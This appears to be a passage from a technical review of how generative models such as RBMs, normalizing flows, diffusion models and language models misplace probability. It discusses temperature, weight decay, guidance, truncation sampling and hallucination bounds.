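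Laboratory success at low temperature also does not prove that the trained model was too spread out. Laboratory tests usually measure whether each sequence works, and cooling can raise the fraction that work even for a perfect model. In the earlier example with two Gaussian clusters, the average surprisal under P is 2.1 nats for samples from P and 1.9 nats for samples from the square of P, so the cooled samples look more plausible than real data. Choosing the highest-scoring sequences for testing, as in the RNA study, has a similar effect to cooling. To measure the trade-off between success rate and diversity, an experiment would have to test sequences from several temperatures and count how many different working sequences each temperature yields.

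### When does a lower temperature fit the data better?

The log-likelihood L can be used to test whether cooling improves a model, without rewarding the model for dropping valid states. As derived earlier, dL/dβ is the average energy of the model's samples minus that of the data, so slight cooling raises the likelihood if the model's samples have the higher average energy. For models without hidden units, Tulinski and colleagues express the same condition in terms of entropy. Cooling helps if the entropy of Q is larger than the average of −ln Q over the data.

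This slope is zero at the likelihood optimum, even for an RBM with far too few hidden units. Larger changes of temperature cannot improve the fit to the training data either, because the cooled model is an RBM of the same size. (A duplicated RBM has twice as many hidden units, so it may fit better.)

Weight decay changes the result. At the maximum of L − (λ/2)·Σᵢⱼ Wᵢⱼ², the gradient of L for each weight is λWᵢⱼ instead of zero. Adding up the effect of scaling every parameter gives

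dL/dβ = λ·Σᵢⱼ Wᵢⱼ²

If the penalty and the weights are not zero, a model trained to the optimum with weight decay always fits its training data better after a little cooling. In the four-pixel model with one hidden unit, a penalty strength of 0.01 left 32% of the probability on images other than 1100 and 0011. The model's parameters all grow in proportion to K, so cooling by β replaces K with βK.

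| Sampling temperature | β | Misplaced share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 32% |
| 0.67 | 1.5 | 12% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4% |
| 0.33 | 3 | 0.4% |

Cooling does no harm here, because the two training images are the only valid ones and remain equally probable. If the training images were a sample from a larger set of valid images, cooling would also take probability from the valid images that are not in the sample.

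Without weight decay, a small dataset has the opposite effect. Training lowers the energy of the training examples, so fresh data usually have a higher average energy. The slope of the log-likelihood with respect to inverse temperature is zero on the training data and therefore usually negative on fresh data, so a slightly higher temperature would fit P better. Scarce data lead to cooling mainly because users add weight decay to prevent overfitting.

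The protein models of Tubiana and colleagues are consistent with this account. Without a penalty, their RBM generated sequences that were close to natural ones and not very diverse. On one family, a penalty strength of 0.03 gave the best log-probability on held-out sequences. They chose 0.25, accepting a slightly worse fit because the weights became sparser and easier to interpret. Their penalty differs from ordinary weight decay, but it also grows with the size of the weights, so slightly lowering the temperature improves the fit to the training data.

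### A Boltzmann machine with an exact solution

Tulinski and colleagues studied the effects of temperature, weight decay and sampling speed in a model simple enough to solve mathematically. A sample from a spherical Boltzmann machine is a list of N real numbers whose squares add up to N, so it is a point on a sphere in N dimensions. The model has no hidden units, and its energy is

E(x) = −½·Σᵢⱼ Wᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ

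The eigenvectors of the weight matrix W are directions in this space, and the larger an eigenvector's eigenvalue, the lower the energy of samples along it. If the largest eigenvalue is below a threshold, the samples scatter almost evenly over the sphere, because there are so many other directions. Above the threshold, a fixed share of each sample's squared length lies along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. Tulinski and colleagues call this change condensation. They solved the model for very large N with statistical physics methods that are not fully rigorous, and checked the results against simulations.

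The training data came from a "teacher", a spherical Boltzmann machine with one preferred direction, so P is known exactly. A "student" model then learned from only two samples. With weak weight decay, the student's samples lined up with a direction close to the teacher's. With stronger weight decay, the weights still pointed in nearly the right direction but were too small to pass the threshold at which samples line up with it, so the samples were almost pure noise. Cooling multiplies all eigenvalues by β and can raise the learned direction's eigenvalue above that threshold.

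Their formulas let us calculate the best β, the one with the lowest forward KL from the teacher. The table assumes a teacher strength of 2.5, one of the values they used, and training that finds the single best set of weights. In fresh data from this teacher, 45% of the squared length lies along the direction that the student learns.

| Weight decay | Share of the student's squared length along that direction at β = 1 | Best β |
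|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 57% | 0.78 |
| 0.385 | 45% | 1 |
| 1 | 19% | 1.5 |
| 1.6 | 0% | 1.8 |
| 3.2 | 0% | 3.6 |

At the best β, the share is 45% in every row. The first row shows the effect of scarce data. The two training examples have 80% of their squared length along the learned direction, because the student learned that direction from them. With weak weight decay, the student partly reproduces this excess and needs a higher sampling temperature. Stronger weight decay more than cancels the excess, so the student needs a lower temperature.

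Changing the temperature cannot add a direction that the weights have not learned. When training is very noisy, the student can condense along a random direction unrelated to the data. The best β is then below 1, which removes the random direction and leaves a model that generates noise.

### Checks on other models

Tulinski and colleagues repeated the experiment with models small enough to list every state. A Boltzmann machine with eight units and no hidden layer, trained on four examples with strong weight decay, had its lowest forward KL at β = 3.5 and its lowest reverse KL at β = 3.3. They also trained an RBM with 16 visible and 3 hidden units on 16 examples, at weight decay strengths of 0.1 and 30, and report that both warming and cooling could improve the fit.

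They then trained Potts models on natural protein sequences. A Potts model is a Boltzmann machine without hidden units, and here each position takes one of 21 values, for the 20 amino acids and a gap. For a family of bacterial signalling proteins with 111 positions, they trained models with 16 strengths of weight decay between 0.01 and 1 and sampled each at 13 temperatures. They took the best β to be the one whose samples most closely matched the data in how pairs of positions varied together. The best β rose steadily from 1 at the weakest weight decay to 1.5 at the strongest. In a second family, with 48 positions and less data, the best β was already about 1.75 at a strength of 0.8.

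A formula that they derived for weak weight decay predicted the trend in both families:

β ≈ 1 + γ·(Σₖ λₖ²cₖ²) / (Σₖ λₖ²cₖ⁴)

Here γ is the strength of weight decay, cₖ is the variance of the data along direction k, and λₖ is the eigenvalue of the weights there. The best β is 1 without weight decay and rises in proportion to γ. The protein result is strong evidence that weight decay causes part of the excess spread, because the data and the model's size were the same at every weight-decay strength.

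The Potts models also show how cooling reduces variety. As β rose, the samples varied more along a few leading directions, where the trained models had varied too little. The total variation along all other directions fell with each increase in β, even before β reached its best value. Well past that value, the samples lost their variation along the leading directions too, as they gathered on a few lowest-energy sequences.

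Cooling may not restore what strong weight decay has removed completely. Tulinski and colleagues trained an RBM with 49 visible and 20 hidden units on the daily returns of 49 US industries, where the main pattern is the whole market moving together. As weight decay increased, the second-strongest pattern in the weights dropped almost to zero while the strongest stayed the same. At that point, the error on later trading days rose by about 0.3 nats per day. It then fell part of the way back, before rising from about 63 to 73 nats when the last pattern disappeared.

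In the spherical model, the reverse KL can similarly rise and then fall as weight decay increases. This happens when the weights come from noisy training, but not in the limit where training finds the single best weights. Tulinski and colleagues also varied the amount of noise in the weights, as opposed to the sampling temperature, and averaged the predictions of many trained models. More noise helped when weight decay was weak, and less noise helped when weight decay was strong.

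### A training sampler that is too slow

In the same study, Tulinski and colleagues tested whether slow sampling during training changes the final distribution. They trained spherical models with one persistent chain and varied how much the chain moved per unit of training time. When it moved quickly, the reverse KL fell and stayed close to its equilibrium value, and stopping early brought no benefit. When it moved slowly, the reverse KL fell almost to the same value, then rose and settled at a higher one. Stopping near the low point gave a better model, and the estimated best stopping time did not depend on the chain's speed.

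The leading eigenvalue overshoots because the negative phase is delayed. The positive phase strengthens the weights along the direction of the data, and the negative phase opposes this only once the chain's samples also line up with that direction. This takes longer when the chain is slow. The direction of the weights also drifts away from that of the data later in training.

The small RBM behaved the same way. When Tulinski and colleagues replaced its chain with exact samples from the model, drawn only occasionally, much of the damage remained. The damage therefore came largely from samples that lagged behind the changing weights, even if each was correct when drawn. In a Potts model of the 27-position simulated protein, a single chain that updated one position per training step left the leading eigenvalue at 19.5, compared with 12.4 at equilibrium. The overshoot disappeared when the chain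 made about three full passes over the positions per training step, or when about 64 chains ran at the slowest update rate.

An overshoot makes the weights too large, so correcting it requires sampling at a higher temperature. The RBMs that Decelle and colleagues trained out of equilibrium produced samples with low energies, which shows that they also need a higher temperature. Slow sampling of this kind therefore cannot explain why sampling at a lower temperature works so well in practice.

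The training of the RNA model makes an overshoot even less likely. Fernandez-de-Cossio-Diaz and colleagues ran 10,000 updates, using 128 persistent chains and 100 steps per update. However, they judged convergence by the pseudolikelihood, which barely changes when a model has a spurious mode far from the data. If such a mode had a lower free energy than the natural sequences, cooling would move more samples into it.

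### What cooling cannot repair

*Autoregressive Boltzmann Generators* (2026) offers some evidence that a poor fit can also make cooling useful. Its networks generate molecular configurations piece by piece, with the temperature applied at each piece. Temperatures near or slightly above 1 worked best for small molecular systems, while larger and more complex systems benefited from lower temperatures. The paper suggests that cooling probably makes up for underfitting, which could come from too little capacity or training.

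For an RBM with too few hidden units, the benefit of sampling at a lower temperature depends on whether the model assigns less probability to the misplaced states than to the valid ones. The fitted four-pixel model with separate halves assigns equal probability to the two training images and the two wrong images that recombine their halves. Cooling keeps these four images equally probable, so at least half of the samples are wrong at every temperature.

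Cooling can make the samples worse. The single Gaussian that best fits two clusters 10 apart has its peak in the gap between them. Raising β to 1.5 lowers its reverse KL from 3.7 to 3.3 nats, but 42% of its samples still lie more than three cluster standard deviations from both clusters, the same share as at β = 1. The share rises to 45% at β = 2. At β = 26 the Gaussian is as narrow as each cluster, and 95% of its samples fall within 2 units of the midpoint.

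## Do models that can be sampled exactly show the same excess?

Normalizing flows and autoregressive models trained by maximum likelihood also generate too many implausible samples, although they need no Markov chain for training or sampling. Adding an objective that depends on the model's own samples, while keeping the same network, improves the samples but sometimes lowers the likelihood by hundreds of nats per image. The likelihood objective and limited capacity can therefore produce the excess without slow sampling. These comparisons measure image quality rather than the share of misplaced probability, so they cannot show how much of an RBM's excess has the same cause.

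### Exact likelihoods and exact samples

A normalizing flow turns Gaussian noise z into an image x through a series of invertible layers. Its log-density is

ln Q(x) = ln N(z) + ln |det ∂z/∂x|

where N is the standard Gaussian density and the determinant measures how much the layers stretch or squeeze space near x. *Density estimation using Real NVP* (2016) introduced a widely used design whose layers make this determinant cheap to compute. To draw a sample, one draws z and runs the layers once.

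An autoregressive model generates one part of the data at a time:

Q(x) = Q(x₁) · Q(x₂|x₁) · Q(x₃|x₁, x₂) · …

Each factor is a distribution over a small set of options, so the model never needs a sum over all states.

In both kinds of model, the partition function is 1 by construction, and training follows the exact likelihood gradient on each batch of data. If such a model misplaces probability, the cause must be the objective, the network's capacity, the amount of data or stopping training too early.

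### The same flow trained on different objectives

In *Comparison of Maximum Likelihood and GAN-based training of Real NVPs*, Danihelka, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues (2017) trained flows of three depths on 32-by-32-pixel photographs of celebrities, each once by maximum likelihood and once as the generator of a Wasserstein GAN. They report the negative log-likelihood in bits per value, where lower is better and a model that assigns every image the same probability scores 8. An image has 3,072 values, so one bit per value is about 2,130 nats per image.

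The deepest likelihood-trained flow scored 4.27 bits on held-out face photographs and 4.35 bits on its own samples, so its samples were about 170 nats less probable, on average, than the photographs. By the test from the previous section, this flow is too spread out, and raising its density to a power slightly above 1 would improve its fit. The RBMs that Decelle and colleagues trained with short chains were too concentrated.

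The adversarially trained flow produced more coherent faces, but its likelihood was worse than a uniform density's. All 19,867 held-out photographs had a low probability, so a few outliers did not cause the poor average. The flow had concentrated its probability on a thin sheet with almost no volume.

The difference in samples was clearest in the shallowest flow. Likelihood training produced samples that were coherent only in local patches, while adversarial training produced recognisable faces. When Danihelka and colleagues trained this flow on both objectives together, its samples were more coherent than with likelihood alone, and its log-density was not much worse. The network could therefore represent a distribution with better samples and nearly the same likelihood. They judged coherence by eye, on one kind of image.

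In *Flow-GAN*, Grover, Dhar and Ermon (2017) ran a similar comparison with automatic scores. The Inception score is higher when a classifier labels each image confidently and the labels vary across images. The MODE score also compares the label frequencies with those in the real data.

| Objective | MNIST log-likelihood (nats) | MNIST MODE score | CIFAR-10 bits per value | CIFAR-10 Inception score |
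|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 3,335 | 7.42 | 3.54 | 2.92 |
| Adversarial | 1,604 | 9.24 | 8.53 | 5.76 |
| Both | 3,343 | 9.37 | 4.21 | 3.90 |

On CIFAR-10, the combined objective improved the samples but lowered the log-likelihood by 0.67 bits per value, or about 1,430 nats per image. On MNIST it improved both, so likelihood training alone had not found the best likelihood the network could reach. The runs used different learning rates and batch sizes, which may explain the 8-nat gain on MNIST.

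### Separating the network from the loss

Lucas and colleagues varied the network and the loss separately. Their baseline was a variational autoencoder, which adds independent Gaussian noise to every pixel and so models any pattern its hidden variables miss as noise. Likelihood training raises the noise level to cover the data. Adversarial training lowers it because the adversary detects the noise, and the likelihood then falls steeply. To reduce this conflict, they put a small invertible network after the decoder, so that the noise is added in a learned feature space instead of to the pixels. They narrowed the decoder to keep the number of weights about the same.

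Sampling from these models is exact, though the likelihoods are bounds. With an ideal discriminator, their adversarial loss equals the reverse KL, so the combined objective covers both directions. The results on CIFAR-10 were:

| Network | Loss | Bits per value | Inception score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise on pixels | Likelihood | 4.4 | 2.0 | 171 |
| Gaussian noise on pixels | Both | 4.4 | 5.1 | 58.6 |
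| With invertible layers | Likelihood | 3.5 | 3.0 | 112 |
| With invertible layers | Both | 3.9 | 7.1 | 28.0 |
| Adversarial baseline | Adversarial | about 7.0 | 6.8 | 31.4 |

A better network under the same loss cut the FID from 171 to 112. Adding the adversarial loss to that network cut it to 28 but lowered the log-likelihood by 0.4 bits per value, or about 850 nats per image. In this experiment, changing the loss reduced the FID more than changing the network did.

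Lucas and colleagues also evaluated published models. PixelCNN++, an autoregressive network, had the best likelihood at 2.9 bits per value, but its Inception score was 5.5, compared with 8.2 for a leading adversarial network. Three models with likelihoods of 3.5 bits had FIDs of 112, 57 and 29. Rounding to a tenth of a bit can hide a difference of about 200 nats, which is still small compared with the 850 nats above.

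### Goodfellow's objection

None of this proves that the direction of the divergence is responsible. In his *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), Goodfellow rejects an explanation he once accepted, that adversarial samples look sharp because adversarial training minimises a different divergence from maximum likelihood. Adversarial training can approximate the forward KL, and the networks still generate sharp samples from a small number of modes. Adversarial networks also often cover fewer modes than their capacity allows, whereas the reverse KL favours as many as the model can fit. Goodfellow therefore attributes the missing modes to a defect in the training procedure. The sharpness might come from the kind of network, since variational autoencoders add noise to each pixel, or from the way a discriminator approximates a divergence.

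In the flow comparisons, both objectives trained the same network, so differences in the network cannot explain the results. The discriminator remains a possible explanation. A network that minimised the forward KL could not drop a mode, so the sharp forward-KL networks must have been minimising something else in practice. We can therefore infer little about what adversarial training does from the name of the divergence. The experiments of Danihelka, Grover and Lucas support a narrower conclusion, that a training signal from the model's own samples improves those samples and that the exact likelihood gradient did not supply enough of this signal.

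### Fine-tuning against mode-covering

Direct discriminative optimisation, the 2025 method of Zheng and colleagues, provides such a signal without a separate discriminator. With Q_ref for the frozen copy that generates the comparison images, the model itself acts as the discriminator, and the probability that an image x is real is

d(x) = σ(ln [Q(x) / Q_ref(x)])

Training raises d on real images and lowers it on samples from the frozen copy. With unlimited capacity, the optimum is Q = P. After each round, the improved model replaces the frozen copy.

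The best evidence about exactly sampled models comes from two autoregressive image generators, which predict a compressed code of each image. The table gives their FID on 256×256 ImageNet images, without any adjustment at sampling time.

| Parameters | After likelihood training | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 310 million | 11.33 | 3.12 |
| 2 billion | 4.74 | 1.79 |

A model with more than six times as many parameters had less than half the FID, as one would expect if limited capacity causes much of the excess. But two rounds of fine-tuning, each taking less than 1% of the original training time, improved the small model more than the extra parameters did. In a test on a diffusion model, continuing with the original loss did not improve the FID, so the problem was not too little training.

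The fine-tuning can also overshoot P, as mentioned earlier, because Zheng and colleagues multiply the log-ratio by a factor β between 0.01 and 0.1. This moves the theoretical optimum to

Q ∝ P^(1/β) · Q_ref^(1 − 1/β)

At β = 0.1 this is P¹⁰/Q_ref⁹, which is much more concentrated than P wherever Q_ref is too spread out. Training stops long before the model reaches that distribution. FID also penalises lost variety, so most of the improvement probably reflects a closer match to the data. *Few-Step Diffusion Language Models via Trajectory Self-Distillation* (2026) has since applied the same objective to text.

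### Guidance

Diffusion models are a weaker test than flows, because they generate images in a limited number of approximate steps. They are informative because their users almost always correct the samples. Guidance runs two networks at each step, a main one and a weaker one, and moves the main prediction D₁ further from the weaker prediction D₀:

D = D₁ + (w − 1)(D₁ − D₀)

With w above 1, this pushes samples towards states where Q₁·(Q₁/Q₀)^(w−1) is large, although the samples do not follow that density exactly.

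Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2024), in *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself*, interpret guidance as removing outliers. They trained a small diffusion network on a branching two-dimensional shape, and many samples landed far outside it. They attribute this to limited capacity combined with a training objective that, like the likelihood, heavily penalises missing any training example. The weaker network used for guidance spreads its probability even more widely, so the ratio Q₁/Q₀ falls with distance from the data and guidance pulls samples back towards the data.

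Suppose Q₁ and Q₀ each give two clusters equal probability and spread probability the same way within each region, but Q₁ puts 10% in the gap between the clusters and Q₀ puts 30% there. At w = 2, the formula gives the gap 2.8% and each cluster 48.6%. The clusters stay equally probable even if one has ten times as many states as the other. Lowering the temperature by squaring Q₁ would instead reduce the wider cluster's share, as shown earlier.

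Karras and colleagues used a smaller, less-trained version of the same network as the guide. On 512-by-512-pixel ImageNet, the FID of a 280-million-parameter model fell from 2.56 to 1.34. The largest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, had an FID of 1.91 without guidance. For a model given no class labels, the FID fell from 11.67 to 3.86. *In-situ Autoguidance* (2025) found a similar removal of outliers without a separate guiding network.

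A test on deliberately damaged networks supports their account. Randomly switching off 5% of the main network's units raised its FID from 2.56 to 4.98. Guidance from a network with 10% of its units switched off brought the FID back to 2.55. When the two networks were damaged in different ways, guidance did not help. The method therefore works when the weaker model makes the same errors as the main one, only larger.

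Backour, Lukoianov and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance as Variance Matching*, dispute this reading. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a text-to-image model, the recommended guidance strength made the error of the denoising prediction larger at every step, by up to four times, whereas guidance that cancelled errors should make it smaller. They propose that a network's prediction, which is an average over possible images, varies less than real images do, and that guidance restores the missing variance. A formula based on this idea gives a strength of 7.44 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, where practitioners use 7.5, and comes close to the usual settings of ten other models.

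They also improved two image models by guiding each away from the other, which is hard to explain if the guide must always be the worse model. They argue that part of the benefit of guidance comes from correcting the errors of a sampler that takes too few steps. If so, the popularity of guidance is only weak evidence that training misplaced probability. Guidance can also damage images. In *Guidance-Induced Activation of Score Estimation Errors in Diffusion Models* (2026), strong guidance on CIFAR-10 distorted colours and destroyed the structure of objects.

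Some probability between modes is useful. *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (2025) notes that some of the samples diffusion models generate between modes of the data are wanted combinations of attributes missing from the training set. The same issue arose for products of experts in Hinton's grid with one empty position.

### Why text generators cut off unlikely words

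Language models are autoregressive, so they can be sampled exactly from Q, but users rarely sample from Q unchanged. *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) points out that the model gives every word in its vocabulary a positive probability at each step, just as an RBM gives every state a positive probability. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) attributes incoherent samples to an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of words that are individually improbable but together receive too much probability. It proposes nucleus sampling, which samples only from the smallest set of words whose combined probability exceeds a threshold.

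Putting probability in the tail lowers the likelihood only slightly, but the errors accumulate. Suppose that at every step a model gives 0.5% of its probability to words that cannot come next. This lowers the log-likelihood by 0.005 nats per word, or 2.5 nats over 500 words. About 92% of 500-word texts sampled from the model will contain at least one such word, since the chance of avoiding them all is 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or about 8%.

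In most language models, as in an RBM, training can adjust the overall scale of the scores that determine probabilities, so at a likelihood optimum a lower temperature would not improve the fit to the training text. But when the model continues its own text, an odd word creates a context unlike those in training, and later predictions can drift. This may explain the 2019 study's finding that text sampled directly from a model was significantly less probable under that model than human text.

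Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) prove in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that truncation, which discards words below a probability threshold, can guarantee that every remaining word has a nonzero true probability. If no probability is wrong by more than some amount, any word the model assigns more than that amount must be possible. They trace some of the errors to the softmax bottleneck, in which a network cannot set every word's probability independently because its internal vector has far fewer dimensions than its vocabulary has words. An RBM has a similar capacity limit because each of its parameters affects many states.

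Truncation also discards valid text. *On the Efficacy of Sampling Adapters* (2023) found that such methods increase precision but reduce recall, and that text quality correlates strongly with the reverse KL between the generator and a reference model.

### Forward and reverse KL in distillation

Distillation trains a small or fast model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. The teacher's distribution serves as P, and the teacher can score the student's samples, so researchers can train on either direction of the KL divergence.

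Kim and Baek (2026) distilled language models for reasoning tasks in *Explain in Your Own Words*. They applied Huszár's generalised Jensen–Shannon divergence, a compromise between the two directions, mainly to words about which the student was uncertain and the teacher confident. Across ten benchmarks, the students were up to 54.4% more accurate than the untrained baseline and up to 40.3% more accurate than the next-best method. The method also changes which words to train on, has the teacher rank the student's suggestions and reduces the student's uncertainty, so the gains cannot be credited to the divergence.

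In video generation, the standard distillation method, distribution matching distillation, minimises the reverse KL from a fast student to a slow teacher. With this objective, students tend to produce oversaturated videos with little variety and weak motion. *CoDMD* counteracts the mode-seeking that the reverse KL allows by adding a loss that compares how similar samples and frames are to one another in the student and the teacher. With students that take four steps instead of 50, it raised the total score on VBench, a video benchmark, from 83.38 to 84.46 for a model with 1.3 billion parameters and from 83.81 to 84.87 for one with 14 billion. Neither study trained the same student with both directions of the KL while keeping everything else fixed.

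### Errors that come from not knowing

Language models also produce fluent falsehoods, and a different argument explains them. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) divide plausible strings into a set V of valid strings and a set E of errors, and show that training produces errors even if the training data contain none.

They turn the generator into a classifier that calls a string valid if its probability under Q exceeds 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The test is an equal mix of valid strings drawn from P and errors drawn at random. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) summarises the result: the generator's error rate is at least twice the classifier's, minus terms for calibration. In full, the bound is

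error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ is the difference between the probabilities that Q and P assign to the set of strings above the threshold. Likelihood training makes δ small because a parameter that raises or lowers the probability of all those strings together has a gradient proportional to δ. In an RBM, the bias of a hidden unit that is on throughout a region plays the same role.

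In the earlier ten-bit example, the training set contains 40 valid strings, leaving 20 valid and 964 invalid strings outside it. A model that cannot distinguish those 20 from the invalid strings scores best on fresh data if it gives two thirds of its probability to the 40 training strings and spreads the rest evenly over the other 984. About 33% of its samples are then invalid, and the bound guarantees at least 27%.

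The earlier *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) reached a similar result for arbitrary facts. As *Innovation* (2026) restates it, a calibrated model's error rate roughly equals the missing mass, the share of the true distribution missing from the training data. The missing mass is one third in the ten-bit example.

The cause here differs from that of mode-covering, which arises when a model cannot represent P and disappears with more capacity. In the ten-bit example, extra capacity would not help, because the model has no information about which unseen strings are valid. An objective that favoured precision could remove the invalid samples only by also dropping the 20 valid strings. More data would help, as would a network whose structure suited the rule. Limited capacity can still make the classification harder, so the two causes can act together.

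In the *Nature* version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues add that tests which count only correct answers reward guessing. In the talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala, one of the researchers, proposed giving a point for a correct answer, none for admitting uncertainty and a negative score for an error. RBMs have no equivalent of admitting uncertainty, because they cannot decline to generate a sample.

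### What carries over to RBMs

The results for flows and autoregressive models show that an RBM with too few hidden units for its data would probably misplace probability even with perfect sampling. They are much weaker evidence about an RBM that is large enough. Some of the excess in flows also comes from a restriction that RBMs do not share. A continuous invertible map cannot split a Gaussian into disconnected pieces, so a flow always leaves at least a narrow path of density between clusters, while an RBM with one hidden unit and large weights can make the probability between them arbitrarily small.

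Lucas and colleagues gave up about 850 nats per image to get better samples of colour photographs, mostly because the likelihood there depends on fine detail. A good model of binarized MNIST can describe a whole digit in about 86 nats. An RBM trained on such data has much less likelihood to gain from fine detail by misplacing probability, so the photograph results probably overstate the trade-off it faces.

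The bound of Kalai and colleagues applies to any type of network whose probabilities are calibrated, including RBMs. It is probably relevant to RBMs trained on a few thousand protein sequences, since the data leave out most valid sequences. An RBM trained with short chains may be far from calibrated, in which case the bound is not very informative.

Among the remedies, guidance has a counterpart for RBMs, but truncation has no direct one because an RBM has no sequence of choices to cut. If F₁ is the free energy of a trained RBM and F₀ is that of an earlier checkpoint, then the guided model at w = 2 has free energy 2F₁ − F₀. This is as easy to compute as F₁, but the guided model is no longer an RBM, so ordinary Gibbs sampling of the two layers would not work.

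The fine-tuning method of Zheng and colleagues would also transfer to RBMs. It needs the ratio of the current model's partition function to that of its frozen copy, which is the average of exp(F_ref − F) over samples from the copy. The copy does not change during a round, so those samples could come from one very long run. If the RBM has well-separated modes, even that run might never reach some of the misplaced probability, and the fine-tuning would then leave it in place.
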